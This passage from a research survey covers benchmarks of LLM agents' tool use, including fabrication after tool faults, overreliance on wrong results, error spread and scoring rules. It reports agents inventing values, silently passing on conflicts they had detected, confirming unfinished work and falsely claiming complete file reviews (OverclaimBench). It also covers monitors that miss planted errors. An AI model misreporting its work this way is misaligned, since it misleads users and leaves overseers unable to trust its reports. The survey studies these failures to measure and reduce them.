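| All nine | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

The two studies probably disagree because they truncated tool results differently. Sethi and colleagues cut the payload before the requested value, so the agent had no value to report. Kaynar and colleagues left data that an agent could still use. In one run, a file tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

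Kaynar and colleagues report that, when faults persisted, agents that had retried a failing call more often were less likely to fabricate. Agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they had repeated the call at most once, 11.9% when they had repeated it twice, and 7.0% when they had repeated it three or more times.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts only repeats of calls that visibly failed. A call that returns partial data appears to succeed, so those runs almost always fall into the group with the fewest repeats. If all 324 of them belong there, removing them lowers that group's fabrication rate from 20.7% to about 15%. When a tool refused access, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The figures therefore don't show that retrying prevents fabrication, although repeated failure clearly doesn't drive it.

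A second experiment gives much better evidence because only the payload varied. On 27 tasks, Kaynar and colleagues injected a fault into the same call each time. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial, so the payload's content must have caused the difference. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and none with a denial, but small for Llama 3.1 8B, at 37% and 33%.

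The researchers call the underlying behaviour "silent ingestion", in which the agent immediately accepts bad data and builds its answer on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once. Repeating the call would have returned degraded data again, so they would have had to check another source.

An agent can't follow instructions for handling a problem it hasn't noticed. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but rose from 38% to 40% on partial data. Having a stronger model supervise the agents cut the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate on partial data fell only to 32.1%. The supervisor stepped in when an error appeared, and partial data produces no error. Similarly, when Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check that each result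 was what they expected, detection of wrong values stayed at about 60%.

### When the tool is right and the model's guess is wrong

A model that learned to distrust its tools would do well on all of these tests but badly on *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026). The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the tool returns a value that contradicts a plausible guess, as in the share price example. The other 250 are control tasks that the model should answer without a tool, such as explaining how dollar-cost averaging works.

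For the 750 traps, a fixed set of rules and two judges vote on whether the model used the result cleanly, skipped the tool, ignored the result or added invented data. For the controls, they check whether the model called a tool unnecessarily and whether its direct answer was right. These are the percentages for six of the 19 models.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented data | Unnecessary call on controls |
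|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00 | 18.57 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 |

Most models lost far more points by skipping the tool than by ignoring its result. Grok 4.3 ignored the result in about 2% of the tasks where it called the tool, compared with 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. The controls show that the Llama models called tools almost regardless of the question.

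"Skipped tool" is too broad a label for a study of hallucination, because it covers both a model that declines to answer and one that falsely claims to have looked something up. Soni left GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B off the leaderboard because they made no working calls on the traps. Several of their answers labeled "skipped tool" still cited a tool by name and gave a plausible value. These are the most serious fabrications in the study.

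The rate of ignored results varied widely by subject. Excluding the two Llama models, the median was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models have stronger priors about share prices and similar figures, and cautions against reading the gap as a difference in difficulty. Both medians also come from the fixed rules alone, which can miss a correct value in an unexpected format. The rules and judges agreed least on finance, so some of the prices counted as ignored may be correct.

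The prompt also affects the scores. In the finance prompt, Soni tells the model that "the tool return is ground truth" and that it must never substitute a remembered value. This makes the right answer clear, but the benchmark then partly measures whether the model follows instructions.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, created the same conflict, but with incorrect tool results. They planted plausible errors in web search results, in summaries written by a second model, and in the output of a program that runs code. One altered search result named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current chancellor. On average, 14 models repeated the planted error in 68.0% of search tasks, 40.1% of summary tasks and 35.5% of code tasks. Even on search questions they could answer correctly without a tool, they repeated the error 56.4% of the time.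 Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeated the error in about half of a smaller set of search tasks.

A model that trusts the returned value over its memory therefore gets full marks under Soni's scoring but fails here. A model often can't tell which case it is in, but it can report the value and add that it looks wrong. Soni's prompt explicitly allows this. Only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a planted search or code error included a warning.

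The models had often detected the conflict. In the code tasks where the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B gave the corrupted answer, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time. This is harder to excuse than accepting a corrupted result without detecting the conflict, because the model had identified the problem but did not tell the user.

### Whether the model could have known

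A researcher who calls a wrong answer a failure of judgement has to show that the model had some way to detect the error. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) argues that fault-injection studies often skip this step. In one of its tasks, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The injected fault blocks the change, but the tool still returns `status: success`, and the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed. The agent ignored evidence if it had already looked up the booking and seen the old flight, but if it hadn't looked, it relied on a tool that reported success.

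The difference is one of timing. Let T_E be the step at which the agent has received enough evidence to contradict the false information, and T_S the step at which it first uses the affected fact:

- If T_E < T_S, the evidence arrived in time, and a wrong answer shows that the agent failed to act on it.
- If T_S < T_E, the evidence arrived too late to prevent the first error.
- If T_E = ∞, the agent never saw any.

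The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as that of the false information, concern the same thing in the same state, and be unaffected by the fault. Combined with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it must also be enough to contradict the claim. The model's own earlier statements don't count as evidence.

He and colleagues tested five models in simulated retail and airline services, across 1,191 runs with a planned fault. They used only cases where an ordinary tool call or information already in the conversation could expose the fault in time. Agents accepted the false confirmation in 101 of the 141 runs in the main flight-change set. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agents never saw contrary evidence, in 27 they saw it too late, and in 17 they saw it in time.

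In the published breakdown, evidence arrived in time in 57 of the 141 runs. The agents accepted the false confirmation in 17 of those runs (30%) and in all 84 of the others. This comparison isn't controlled, because the agents decided whether to look. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the booking in every run and was wrong once, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked and was wrong in all 30 of its runs.

DeepSeek's 30 errors are evidence of poor checking, since a lookup was available and an agent that changes a customer's booking ought to confirm that the change went through. The objection is right, however, that the errors don't show DeepSeek would ignore contradictory information it had received.

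Agents can also miss a contradiction within a single record. In another set of runs, He and colleagues altered a booking so that the return flight came before the outbound one. The agents used the false date in all 149 runs.

### Applying the test to the other studies

Sethi and colleagues' results mostly hold despite this objection. A string like `#Zx!!` shows the model, before it answers, that it has no balance to report. The main exception is the empty result, because a message such as "no rows returned" may be true.

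That exception matters more for Singh, who reports fabrication in 56.6% of responses. One of the four payloads in that test is an empty list with a success code, which ordinary software also returns when no record matches. If a model replies that no profile data is available for the user, Singh counts the reply as fabrication, even though the model could not tell a broken service from an unknown customer. A cautious model would say that the search returned nothing, without claiming that no record exists. The fabrication label is fair for another payload, which contains an unexplained error code and no data.

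In Kaynar and colleagues' study, the objection applies to the fault that produced the most fabrication. If nothing in the payload showed that rows were missing, the agent correctly summed the data it had received, and its wrong total of $32,000 is closer to an undetected data error than to an invention. Every task offered another way to find the answer, but the results don't show how often an agent saw contrary evidence before answering. The 38.3% figure therefore measures how readily bad data reaches the user.

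That rate may also be too low. Of the 324 runs with a planned partial-data fault, 17 never triggered the fault, and in another 84 it changed nothing, for instance because the payload had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, where the data was degraded, the rate there was about 56%.

Some of the gap Kraishan reports between explicit errors and wrong values must reflect what the models could detect. A timeout is always visible, but a model can detect a number that the test software has shifted by 20% to 60% only if something else in the task contradicts it, as when a car's fuel level exceeds the size of its tank. The 41% of wrong values that went unnoticed therefore include some that no model could have caught.

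In ToolFailBench the payload is correct by design, and the model has it before answering, so "ignored result" is a fair label. The tests by Yang, Song and colleagues need more careful interpretation, since a remembered fact isn't good evidence against a fresh search result. A country may have a new chancellor, for example, and a model that trusted its training over the news would often be wrong. Their code tasks are stronger evidence of overreliance because the model can check the arithmetic. The sum of two positive numbers can't be negative, and the models did reject errors more often when the sign had flipped.

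Failures with no visible sign are common in real tools. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific databases that agents use through a shared platform and confirmed 91 such failures. They traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the code connecting those interfaces to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. Because the researchers looked for likely faults, the count doesn't measure how often failures occur in normal use. They also noticed that the agent usually disclosed outright errors but often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

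When a tool returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records with no sign that the rest are missing, a more honest model won't help much. The developer has to make the tool report the total or add software that checks the results. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) presents a checker that compares each result with rules drawn from normal runs or from the tool's public specification, and alerts the agent when a result breaks one. Agents completed more tasks with these alerts, but control tests showed that the gain came from the list of alternative tools in each alert, not from the description of the problem. The near-zero rates of dishonest answers after signalled failures suggest that turning a silent failure into an explicit error would also make agents' answers more honest, but the higher completion rate isn't evidence of that.

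## Depth as length: multi-step runs and final reports

An agent that accepts a bad value usually uses it in later calls, so the harm depends on how much of the task is left. Benchmarks with long tasks can measure this, but length doesn't guarantee diagnostic depth. A benchmark that puts an agent through thirty dependent calls and checks only the final answer has a long chain, which ToolMATH measures in hops, but almost no diagnostic depth. ToolBeHonest has diagnostic depth but never runs a tool.

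### How one invented value spreads

In an invented example, a customer writes to a shop's assistant, "My desk lamp arrived broken. Please send a new one and tell me when it will come." The assistant needs a customer number, which the customer hasn't given, so it makes one up.

| Step | Call | Payload | Source of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_latest_order(customer="C-1042")` | Order 7731, desk lamp, sent to Leeds | Invented |
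| 2 | `send_replacement(order="7731")` | Replacement R-88 created | Payload of step 1 |
| 3 | `get_delivery_date(replacement="R-88")` | 12 March | Payload of step 2 |

The assistant tells the customer that the lamp will arrive on 12 March. But C-1042 belongs to someone in Leeds who bought the same lamp, so the lamp goes to them instead. The run contains only one invented value. The arguments in steps 2 and 3 come from payloads, and the final message matches the last payload, so a checker that looks only at the end of the run finds nothing wrong.

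A single-step test usually gives the model a correct history and scores its next call. A test of step 2 supplies a genuine order number, and the model passes. A test of step 1 catches the invented number but ends there, so it can't show whether the model would notice the problem if the tool returned an order for a kettle.

A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Let e be the chance that a model introduces an unsupported value at any one step, and r the chance that it later notices and repairs it. If the steps are alike and independent, the chance that a run of n steps ends without such an error is

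(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If the error rate per step, e, is 2% and the model repairs none of its errors, a 20-step run ends with no uncorrected errors 67% of the time. If the model repairs half of its errors, a repair rate r of 50%, that rises to 82%. A single-step test is enough to estimate e, but estimating r takes a longer run. Both percentages assume that steps are independent. In real runs they aren't, since an invented number often produces an empty result, which makes the model more likely to invent something else.

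### What one wrong argument does to a run

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) planted errors in agents' tool calls to find out how often the agents recover. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. After the model wrote its first tool call, the test software replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The tool ran normally, and the agent received the result for Manchester and continued.

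Each altered run had a control run in which the same model did the same task without the planted error, so the difference between the two error rates is the effect of that error.

Gurram scored the runs with a fixed program that recomputes what the tools should have returned. A run counts as correct only if it passes every check that applies:

- Tools: the agent made all the necessary calls.
- Parameters: the tools received the right arguments.
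- State: a task that changes records left the right records behind.
- Answer: the values in the final message match the correct payloads.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the planted error raised the error rate by 22.0 points, from 52.4% to 74.5% (figures are rounded). In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed validation, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents solved 277 of these 376 tasks without the planted error but failed 186 of those 277 (67%) with it, so r in the formula above was at most about one third.

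In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 135 of these, the final message also contained values that the correct payload didn't support. The other 22 count as wrong only because of the call.

The experiment measures recovery rather than hallucination, because the model didn't invent the planted value. It probably also makes recovery too easy. An agent that asked about London and got Manchester can notice the mismatch, but when an agent invents C-1042, the tool returns exactly what it asked for.

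The result also depends heavily on the scoring. On the same pairs, a panel of three judges put the effect at only 2.5 points, and a text-matching rule scored the answers slightly higher when errors had been planted. Both methods compared the answer with stored descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which don't contain the right temperature.

Two models seemed almost immune to the planted errors because they mostly didn't run tools, so a wrong argument had no way to affect later steps through a tool's output. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o mini mostly wrote calls that failed validation or never ran. A robustness score based on planted errors therefore rewards a model for making up its results instead of running tools.

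Gurram measured fabricated tool results separately in 13 models, counting the runs in which a model reported a result without running any tool. The share of such runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge flagged.

Much of the fabrication came from the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. In 469 runs by proprietary models, no tool call was executed. In 462 of these, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native calling format. The rates therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and a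 developer could prevent many of these fabrications by rejecting any answer that arrives with an unexecuted call.

Planted arguments are harder to stop. A simple monitor that watched for repeated tool errors fired on 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the same tasks without interference, because a call about Manchester is valid and raises no error. Gurram suggests comparing each executed argument with the user's request, which would also have stopped the lamp order at step 1.

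The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the harness didn't show them the tools' parameter lists, which caused many malformed calls. Newer models with a better harness would probably do better in both kinds of run. It would still be worth repeating the test to see whether they recover more often from a bad value.

### Finding the step where an error began

When an agent gives a wrong answer after a long trajectory, the developer needs to know which step to fix. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify that step. It contains 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps, and the agent reached a wrong answer in 443 of them. Ten annotators labelled the type of error, the step responsible and the cause.

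The definition of the responsible step is counterfactual. Let y(τ) be the answer that trajectory τ produced and y* the right answer. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the trajectory that results from correcting step t and letting the agent continue. The candidate steps are

H(τ) = { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

and the responsible step is the earliest one in this set. In the lamp example that is step 1, because the run would have gone well if the assistant had asked for the customer number. Correcting step 3 would have changed nothing.

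The annotators applied this definition by reading each trajectory and tracing the error backward, with help from solutions drafted by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases.

The table gives the percentage of faulty trajectories in which three of the 13 tested models named the right step.

| Category | What it covers | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Random guessing |
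|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A false premise or a misdirected subgoal | 31.3 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
| Retrieval | A poor query, a false source or a distorted summary | 26.8 | 45.1 | 30.5 | 8.8 |
| Reasoning | A wrong inference or calculation | 57.6 | 64.4 | 44.9 | 10.3 |
| Human interaction | Wrong information from the user | 39.7 | 50.7 | 43.8 | 7.4 |
| Tool use | A missing, needless or conflicting call, or a wrong argument | 4.9 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 7.2 |
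| All | | 32.7 | 41.1 | 33.4 | 8.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The eight open-weight models averaged 10.9%, barely better than guessing. Tool use was by far the hardest category for the five proprietary models, which averaged 11.6% on it. The paper's abstract presents that average as the best model's score, but the best model scored 14.6%.

Human annotators, by contrast, agreed on the step most often (85.4%) in the tool-use tasks. A model has to decide that a run went wrong before it can name a step, and a missing call is easy to overlook when every call in the log succeeded. GPT-5 may therefore have scored below chance because it judged many of these runs to be free of errors.

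Models score lower on the benchmark than they would on ordinary runs, because Liu, Yang and colleagues kept only trajectories on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed. Those four were also among the 13 models they tested.

Longer trajectories were harder. GPT-5 found the right step in 40.3% of those with up to five steps but 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Some of that drop is inevitable because a longer trajectory has more steps to choose from. GPT-5's overall score rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it was shown one step at a time and stopped at the first error it reported, but this used more than three times as many tokens.

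AgentHallu also counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, even one caused by an arithmetic slip, but doesn't count a run that invents a value and reaches the right answer by luck. A study of honesty should count the invented value and exclude the arithmetic slip, although AgentHallu's definition suits a developer who mainly wants to fix wrong answers.

### Repairs that move the error

Finding the faulty step helps only if the repair lasts. Qi and colleagues tested five published methods that train or steer a model away from tool hallucinations, and found that the methods mostly moved the errors to other tools. They use the term "hallucination escape" for a repair that reduces errors with the tool declarations used to develop it but increases them with others, leaving the average no lower than before. The term does not refer to errors that reach the final answer.

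Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B received about 1,000 requests with six versions of the tool declarations. One was standard. The others replaced the right tool with an equivalent one under a new name, rewrote its description, renamed its arguments, made all three changes, or added similar-sounding distractor tools. A correct call was always possible.

Gorilla's training method, for example, cut Llama's error rate from 22.7% to 13.2% with the standard declarations, but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% when the right tool had a new name. On average, the five methods lowered the error rate by 8.0 points on the standard version but raised it by about 2.7 points per version on the other five. Even when the tools stayed the same, between 37% and 50% of the requests the methods fixed came with a new error on a related request that needed a different tool.

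Qi and colleagues traced the cause to the models' bias toward particular tools. They trained probes to detect when that bias conflicted with the declared tools. In the conflicting cases, Llama chose a wrong or unavailable tool 19.6% of the time when the probe's signal was weakest and 81.2% of the time when it was strongest. The repair methods had strengthened the bias, and those that strengthened it most had the most errors across the six versions.

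That is only a correlation across a few methods. An intervention called EscapeGuard provides better evidence. It increases the model's attention to the declared names and descriptions whenever the probe detects a conflict. This lowered the average error rate across the six versions by 23.6 points, which is hard to explain unless the models had been attending too little to the declarations.

All of these tests involve single calls, so they don't measure how errors spread. A long run may use many different tools, and a repair that reduces errors with one tool but increases them with another could easily leave the whole run no safer.

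### Conversations that build on their own errors

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error can spread to later replies without any further tool calls. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about law, medicine, academic research and coding. A second model plays the user and writes follow-up questions based on the conversation so far.

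The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. Outside coding, a judge then looks up each source, reads the full text where necessary, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test is a hallucination:

H = hallucinated claims / claims that the judge could check

For coding, the judge looks for packages, imports and functions that don't exist.

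Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it, the lowest of any configuration. Even with search, models cited real sources for details that weren't in them. For example, one claim cited a real paper as evidence that the question set SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would not have caught the error.

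The rate rose in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to early errors carrying forward. This is plausible, but the follow-up questions may also become more specific and therefore harder. A paired test like Gurram's, with and without a planted error in the first reply, would separate the two explanations.

HalluHard also can't trace a false detail to its origin. The judge reads the cited source but not the model's search record, so a model that distorted a page it had read gets the same label as one that never opened the page.

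### The log, the state and the report

A long run leaves three things to check: the log of tool calls, the final state of the system, and the report to the user. Any one of them can look correct even when another is wrong.

| What the benchmark checks | Compared with | Result in the lamp example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call log | The request, the toolset and earlier payloads | Reveals the invented customer number | A false final message, or a tool that reports success but does nothing |
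| Final state | The records that the task should leave | Reveals a replacement sent to the wrong person | Inventions in tasks that only look things up |
| Report | The call log | Finds no fault, because 12 March is in the last payload | An early invention that later payloads seem to confirm |

Gurram's program combines all three, which is possible because the tools are simulated. Most benchmarks rely mainly on one.

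Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* argues for checking the state. In its example, a traveller asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's `special_requests` field is still empty. A judge that read only the conversation might pass the run, and the traveller would discover the failure at check-in.

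ThinkingBox starts every run from the same records and compares the records at the end with the expected ones. It doesn't normally require a particular order of calls, since an agent might sensibly open a support ticket before a booking. A judge assesses only what the records can't show, such as whether the agent warned that a quiet room depends on availability.

Microsoft tested 12 models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times to see how consistent the models were. GPT-5.4 scored highest, completing 65.4% of runs, and Mistral Large 3 scored lowest, with 4.7%. Microsoft then assigned each failed run to one main category. On average, 77.5% of failures involved a tool error or failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover, 12.1% a wrong change to the records, 7.9% a poor final response, and 2.5% a change the agent never attempted.

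These categories don't show how often agents confirmed work they hadn't done, which is the failure in Microsoft's opening example. An agent could give a false confirmation after either a tool error or a missing change. An agent that admitted to the traveller that it couldn't add the request would also fail the task. The scores therefore measure how reliably agents finish the job, and a developer who wants to know whether agents admit failure also has to check their final reports.

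A state check should cover the whole system, not just the record the user asked to change. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares everything in the environment before and after a run, so it can detect unrelated records that the agent altered or deleted. Suppose the shop's assistant realised its mistake and sent a second lamp to the right customer. A check of that customer's order would pass, but a full comparison would also find the parcel on its way to Leeds.

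### Reports that overstate the work

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to compare agents' reports with their logs. An agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief that includes how it scoped the review. The five scenarios are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a team's backlog of tasks. The collections contain between 100 and 519 scored files. Each collection fits within the proprietary models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

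Under a generous rule, a file counted as touched if a tool returned at least one line that appears in no other file. When an agent missed some files, a judge compared its report with the list of files it had touched and recorded whether the agent disclosed the gap, did not mention it, or claimed to have read everything.

The 12 agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they didn't tell the user. The table shows the percentage of all runs with each outcome for six of the agents.

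| Agent | Touched every file | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0 | 3.0 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0 | 21.0 | 8.0 | 31.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 54.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 |
| All 12 | 32.1 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 35.9 |

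Grok 4.6 didn't mention the gap in more than half of its runs, so its users were no better informed than those of agents that made false claims. If the benchmark counted only false claims, Grok would look like the most honest agent. Gemini's figures cover only two scenarios because it refused the other three on security grounds.

The false claims substantially overstated how much the agents had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

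Some omissions are more subtle. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" in the release check. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. A checker that only looked for false statements would pass this report, although most readers would wrongly conclude that the agent had read every module. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and identified the unread files as the main gap.

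These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so an agent asked to review ten files would probably do much better. However, the generous reading rule makes agents look more accurate than a stricter rule would. GPT-5.6-sol's statement that it had read all 240 proofs counts as accurate because it touched every one, even though it received only 57% of their lines.

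To see whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The misses came mostly from unread evidence, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that disclosed a gap let their users know the review was incomplete, but they missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of those runs were in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot.

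Delegation helped agents cover more of the material. In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are additional copies of a model that do part of the work. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and the share of all runs that misled the user fell from 46.0% to 30.5%. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, from which Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. That comparison can mislead because the reviews that remained incomplete may have been the hardest. A user who requires subagents is less likely to get a misleading report, but has even less reason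 to trust an agent that reports no gaps.

The agents' training may explain this. If a grader sees only the final message, it may reward a confident report of finished work more than an honest report of partial work. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. They didn't test the explanation directly, which would require training otherwise identical models, some with graders that see the log and others with graders that don't.

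A false report can also cause further errors, because other agents may rely on it when they resume the work. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined real coding sessions in which an agent eventually admitted to a false report. The most common fault was overstating how well the task had gone, and the others were misreporting observations, crediting evidence to the wrong source, and giving faulty technical explanations. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded response and execution time. These averages cover only false reports that came to light, so they don't measure the effects of those that nobody notices.

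## Scoring rules, control tasks and judges

A benchmark score is usually one count divided by another, and the designer chooses both. In Smyth and colleagues' delegation experiment, for example, misleading reports became rarer as a share of all runs but more common as a share of incomplete reviews.

### One set of runs, several hallucination rates

Suppose a travel assistant carries out four tasks.

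| Task | Tool calls | Hallucinated calls | Final message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight status | 1 | 1, with an invented flight number | Gives the status of the wrong flight |
| Weekend itinerary | 8 | 1, with an invented hotel ID that returned an error | Gives a sound itinerary based on the other seven results |
| Exchange rate | 1 | 0 | Gives the correct rate |
| Refund | 0 | 0 | Explains that it has no refund tool |

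Its hallucination rate could be any of these:

- Per call: 2 of the 10 calls, or 20%.
- Per task: 2 of the 4 tasks include a hallucinated call, or 50%.
- Per final answer: 1 of the 4 final messages misinforms the user, or 25%.

The rate per final answer matters most to someone who only reads the answers. The rate per call matters more when calls can send money or delete records, because a bad call does its harm before the model writes its answer.

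Extra calls without hallucinations easily lower the rate per call. If the assistant added ten pointless but well-founded lookups to the itinerary, its rate would fall to 10% without any benefit to users. The rate per task depends on chain length, because a model has far more chances to hallucinate in a 20-call task than in a one-call task. Two benchmarks can therefore report very different rates per task for a model that behaves the same way in both.

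Some scores also give partial credit. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test of phone assistants, reports a progress rate of k/n, where n is the number of turns in a conversation and k is the number the model gets right before its first error. A model that first goes wrong in the fourth of five turns scores 60%, even if the user's task is never completed.

### RelyToolBench: data and metrics

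Xu and colleagues presented RelyToolBench at ICML 2025. Its tasks come from *StableToolBench* (2024), a more repeatable version of ToolBench, which relied on real web services that had degraded until only 44.4% of calls succeeded. StableToolBench replays a stored response if it has one and otherwise calls the real service. If that fails, it uses GPT-4-Turbo to simulate the response.

| Set | Tasks | How Xu and colleagues made it | Solvable |
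|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 348 | Kept the StableToolBench task | Yes |
| Missing parameter | 262 | Had a language model hide details that a tool call needs | No |
| Unmatched tools | 348 | Replaced the tools with irrelevant ones | No |
| Total | 958 | | |

They describe no human check that the altered tasks are unsolvable. This is a weakness because Yang and colleagues found many loopholes in tasks made in similar ways.

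The evaluator labels each call using the four-type classification. For each task, the tool hallucination rate is

H = hallucinated calls / all calls, or 0 if the model made no calls

and the benchmark averages H over tasks. For the travel assistant, this gives (1 + 1/8 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 28%, a fourth figure for the same runs. The zero for tasks without calls is a flaw, because a model that skips the tool and makes up its output gets a perfect hallucination rate.

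The Reliable Pass Rate is meant to catch successes that rest on hallucinations:

RePR = pass rate − task hallucination rate

When a task passes but contains a hallucinated call, a judge decides whether the final answer uses that call's result. If it does, the task loses its pass and counts toward the task hallucination rate. In the travel example, the itinerary would keep its pass because the hotel call contributed nothing to it. Failed tasks never count toward this rate because they already count as failures.

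This correction lowers Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate from 82.6% to a RePR of 65.3%, so about a fifth of its passes relied on hallucinated calls. One likely reason these tasks still passed is that an imitated service can return a plausible record for an invented ID, as happened with `project123`.

### RelyToolBench: results

Xu and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and three small open models. They also trained the open models with Relign, their method for teaching a model to switch tools or ask the user when it can't make a well-founded tool call.

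| Model | RePR (%) | Tool hallucination rate (%) | Calls per task | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.3 | 17.9 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.4 | 63.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 50.8 | 2.2 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Relign | 77.2 | 14.6 | 1.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 49.2 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Relign | 73.0 | 17.6 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
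| ToolLLaMA 7B | 62.5 | 56.5 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| ToolLLaMA 7B with Relign | 69.1 | 18.3 | 0.9 | 12.4 |

These models are now old, but the results still show that the ranking depends on the metric. Llama with Relign has the highest RePR, while GPT-4o has the lowest hallucination rate and the highest utility. ToolLLaMA with Relign scores about four points lower than GPT-4o mini on RePR but higher on utility, partly because it makes fewer than half as many calls.

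The test's prompt warns every model that its tools may not fit and that the request may lack a required value, so the rates could be higher for users who give no such warning. The averages give equal weight to three groups, which range from 182 to 425 tasks, so a task in the smallest group counts more than twice as much as one in the largest.

### What the utility score rewards

The utility score combines success, efficiency and hallucination in one number:

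utility = R − C − P

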